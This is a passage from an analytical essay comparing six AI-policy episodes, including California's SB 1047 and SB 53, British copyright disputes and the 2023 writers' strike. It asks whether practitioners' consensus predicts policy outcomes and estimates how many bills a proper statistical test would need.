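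| Case | What practitioners wanted | How united | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Researchers disagreed | Badly split | Vetoed | Company lobbying, senior Democrats |
| SB 53, 2025 | Transparency, whistleblower protection | Fairly united | Became law | Narrower bill, backing from AI companies |
| British opt-out, 2026 | No opt-out | Nearly unanimous | Government dropped its preference | Famous supporters, easier to do nothing |
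| British duty to disclose training data | A new law | Nearly unanimous | None by October 2026 | Government reorganisation, AI companies' interests |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limits on studios' use of AI | Nearly unanimous | Mostly won, by contract | The strike |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2015 | A ban | Strong majority | No treaty by end of 2025 | Military rivalry |

Governments decided five of these cases. Practitioners were more or less united in four of them and got what they wanted in two. Always guessing that no new rule would appear would have been right in three of those four, and also for SB 1047. In this tiny sample, practitioners' views predicted outcomes less accurately than that simple guess.

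Organisation looks like the strongest of the rival causes. The writers were organised, and they won more than any other group in the table. British creators had something similar in their trade bodies and celebrities, which was enough to stop a proposal. AI researchers have prestige but no union, and when they disagree, politicians can choose the side that suits them.

Disagreement among experts probably made SB 1047 easier to veto. But governments can say no even when practitioners agree, since nearly all creators want disclosure and haven't got it. Public opinion seems to limit what politicians will do without deciding particular bills. A large majority of voters reportedly supported SB 1047, and a similar majority of local officials supported regulation in general, but most proposals still failed.

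The influence of money is the hardest to judge. Companies and investors opposed SB 1047, which failed, and some of them then supported SB 53, which became law. This fits equally well with the industry getting its way and with legislators learning from the failed bill and writing a better one. Business also didn't win every time, since the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53.

Six cases with at least four possible causes can fit almost any explanation. They also aren't a fair sample, because people remember the fights that made the news, and few people write about the hundreds of AI bills that died in committee without a letter for or against them. The cases overlap too, since Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the failure of SB 1047, and the two British cases are part of one campaign.

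A proper test would need many more bills and a poll of practitioners before each decision. If the simple guess is right 80% of the time and practitioners' opinion is right 90% of the time, researchers would need about 107 unrelated bills for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 93% of bills fail, as in the American states in 2023, and practitioners were right 97% of the time, they would need about 260. State legislatures introduce enough AI bills for that within a couple of years, but someone would have to poll illustrators and programmers about every one.
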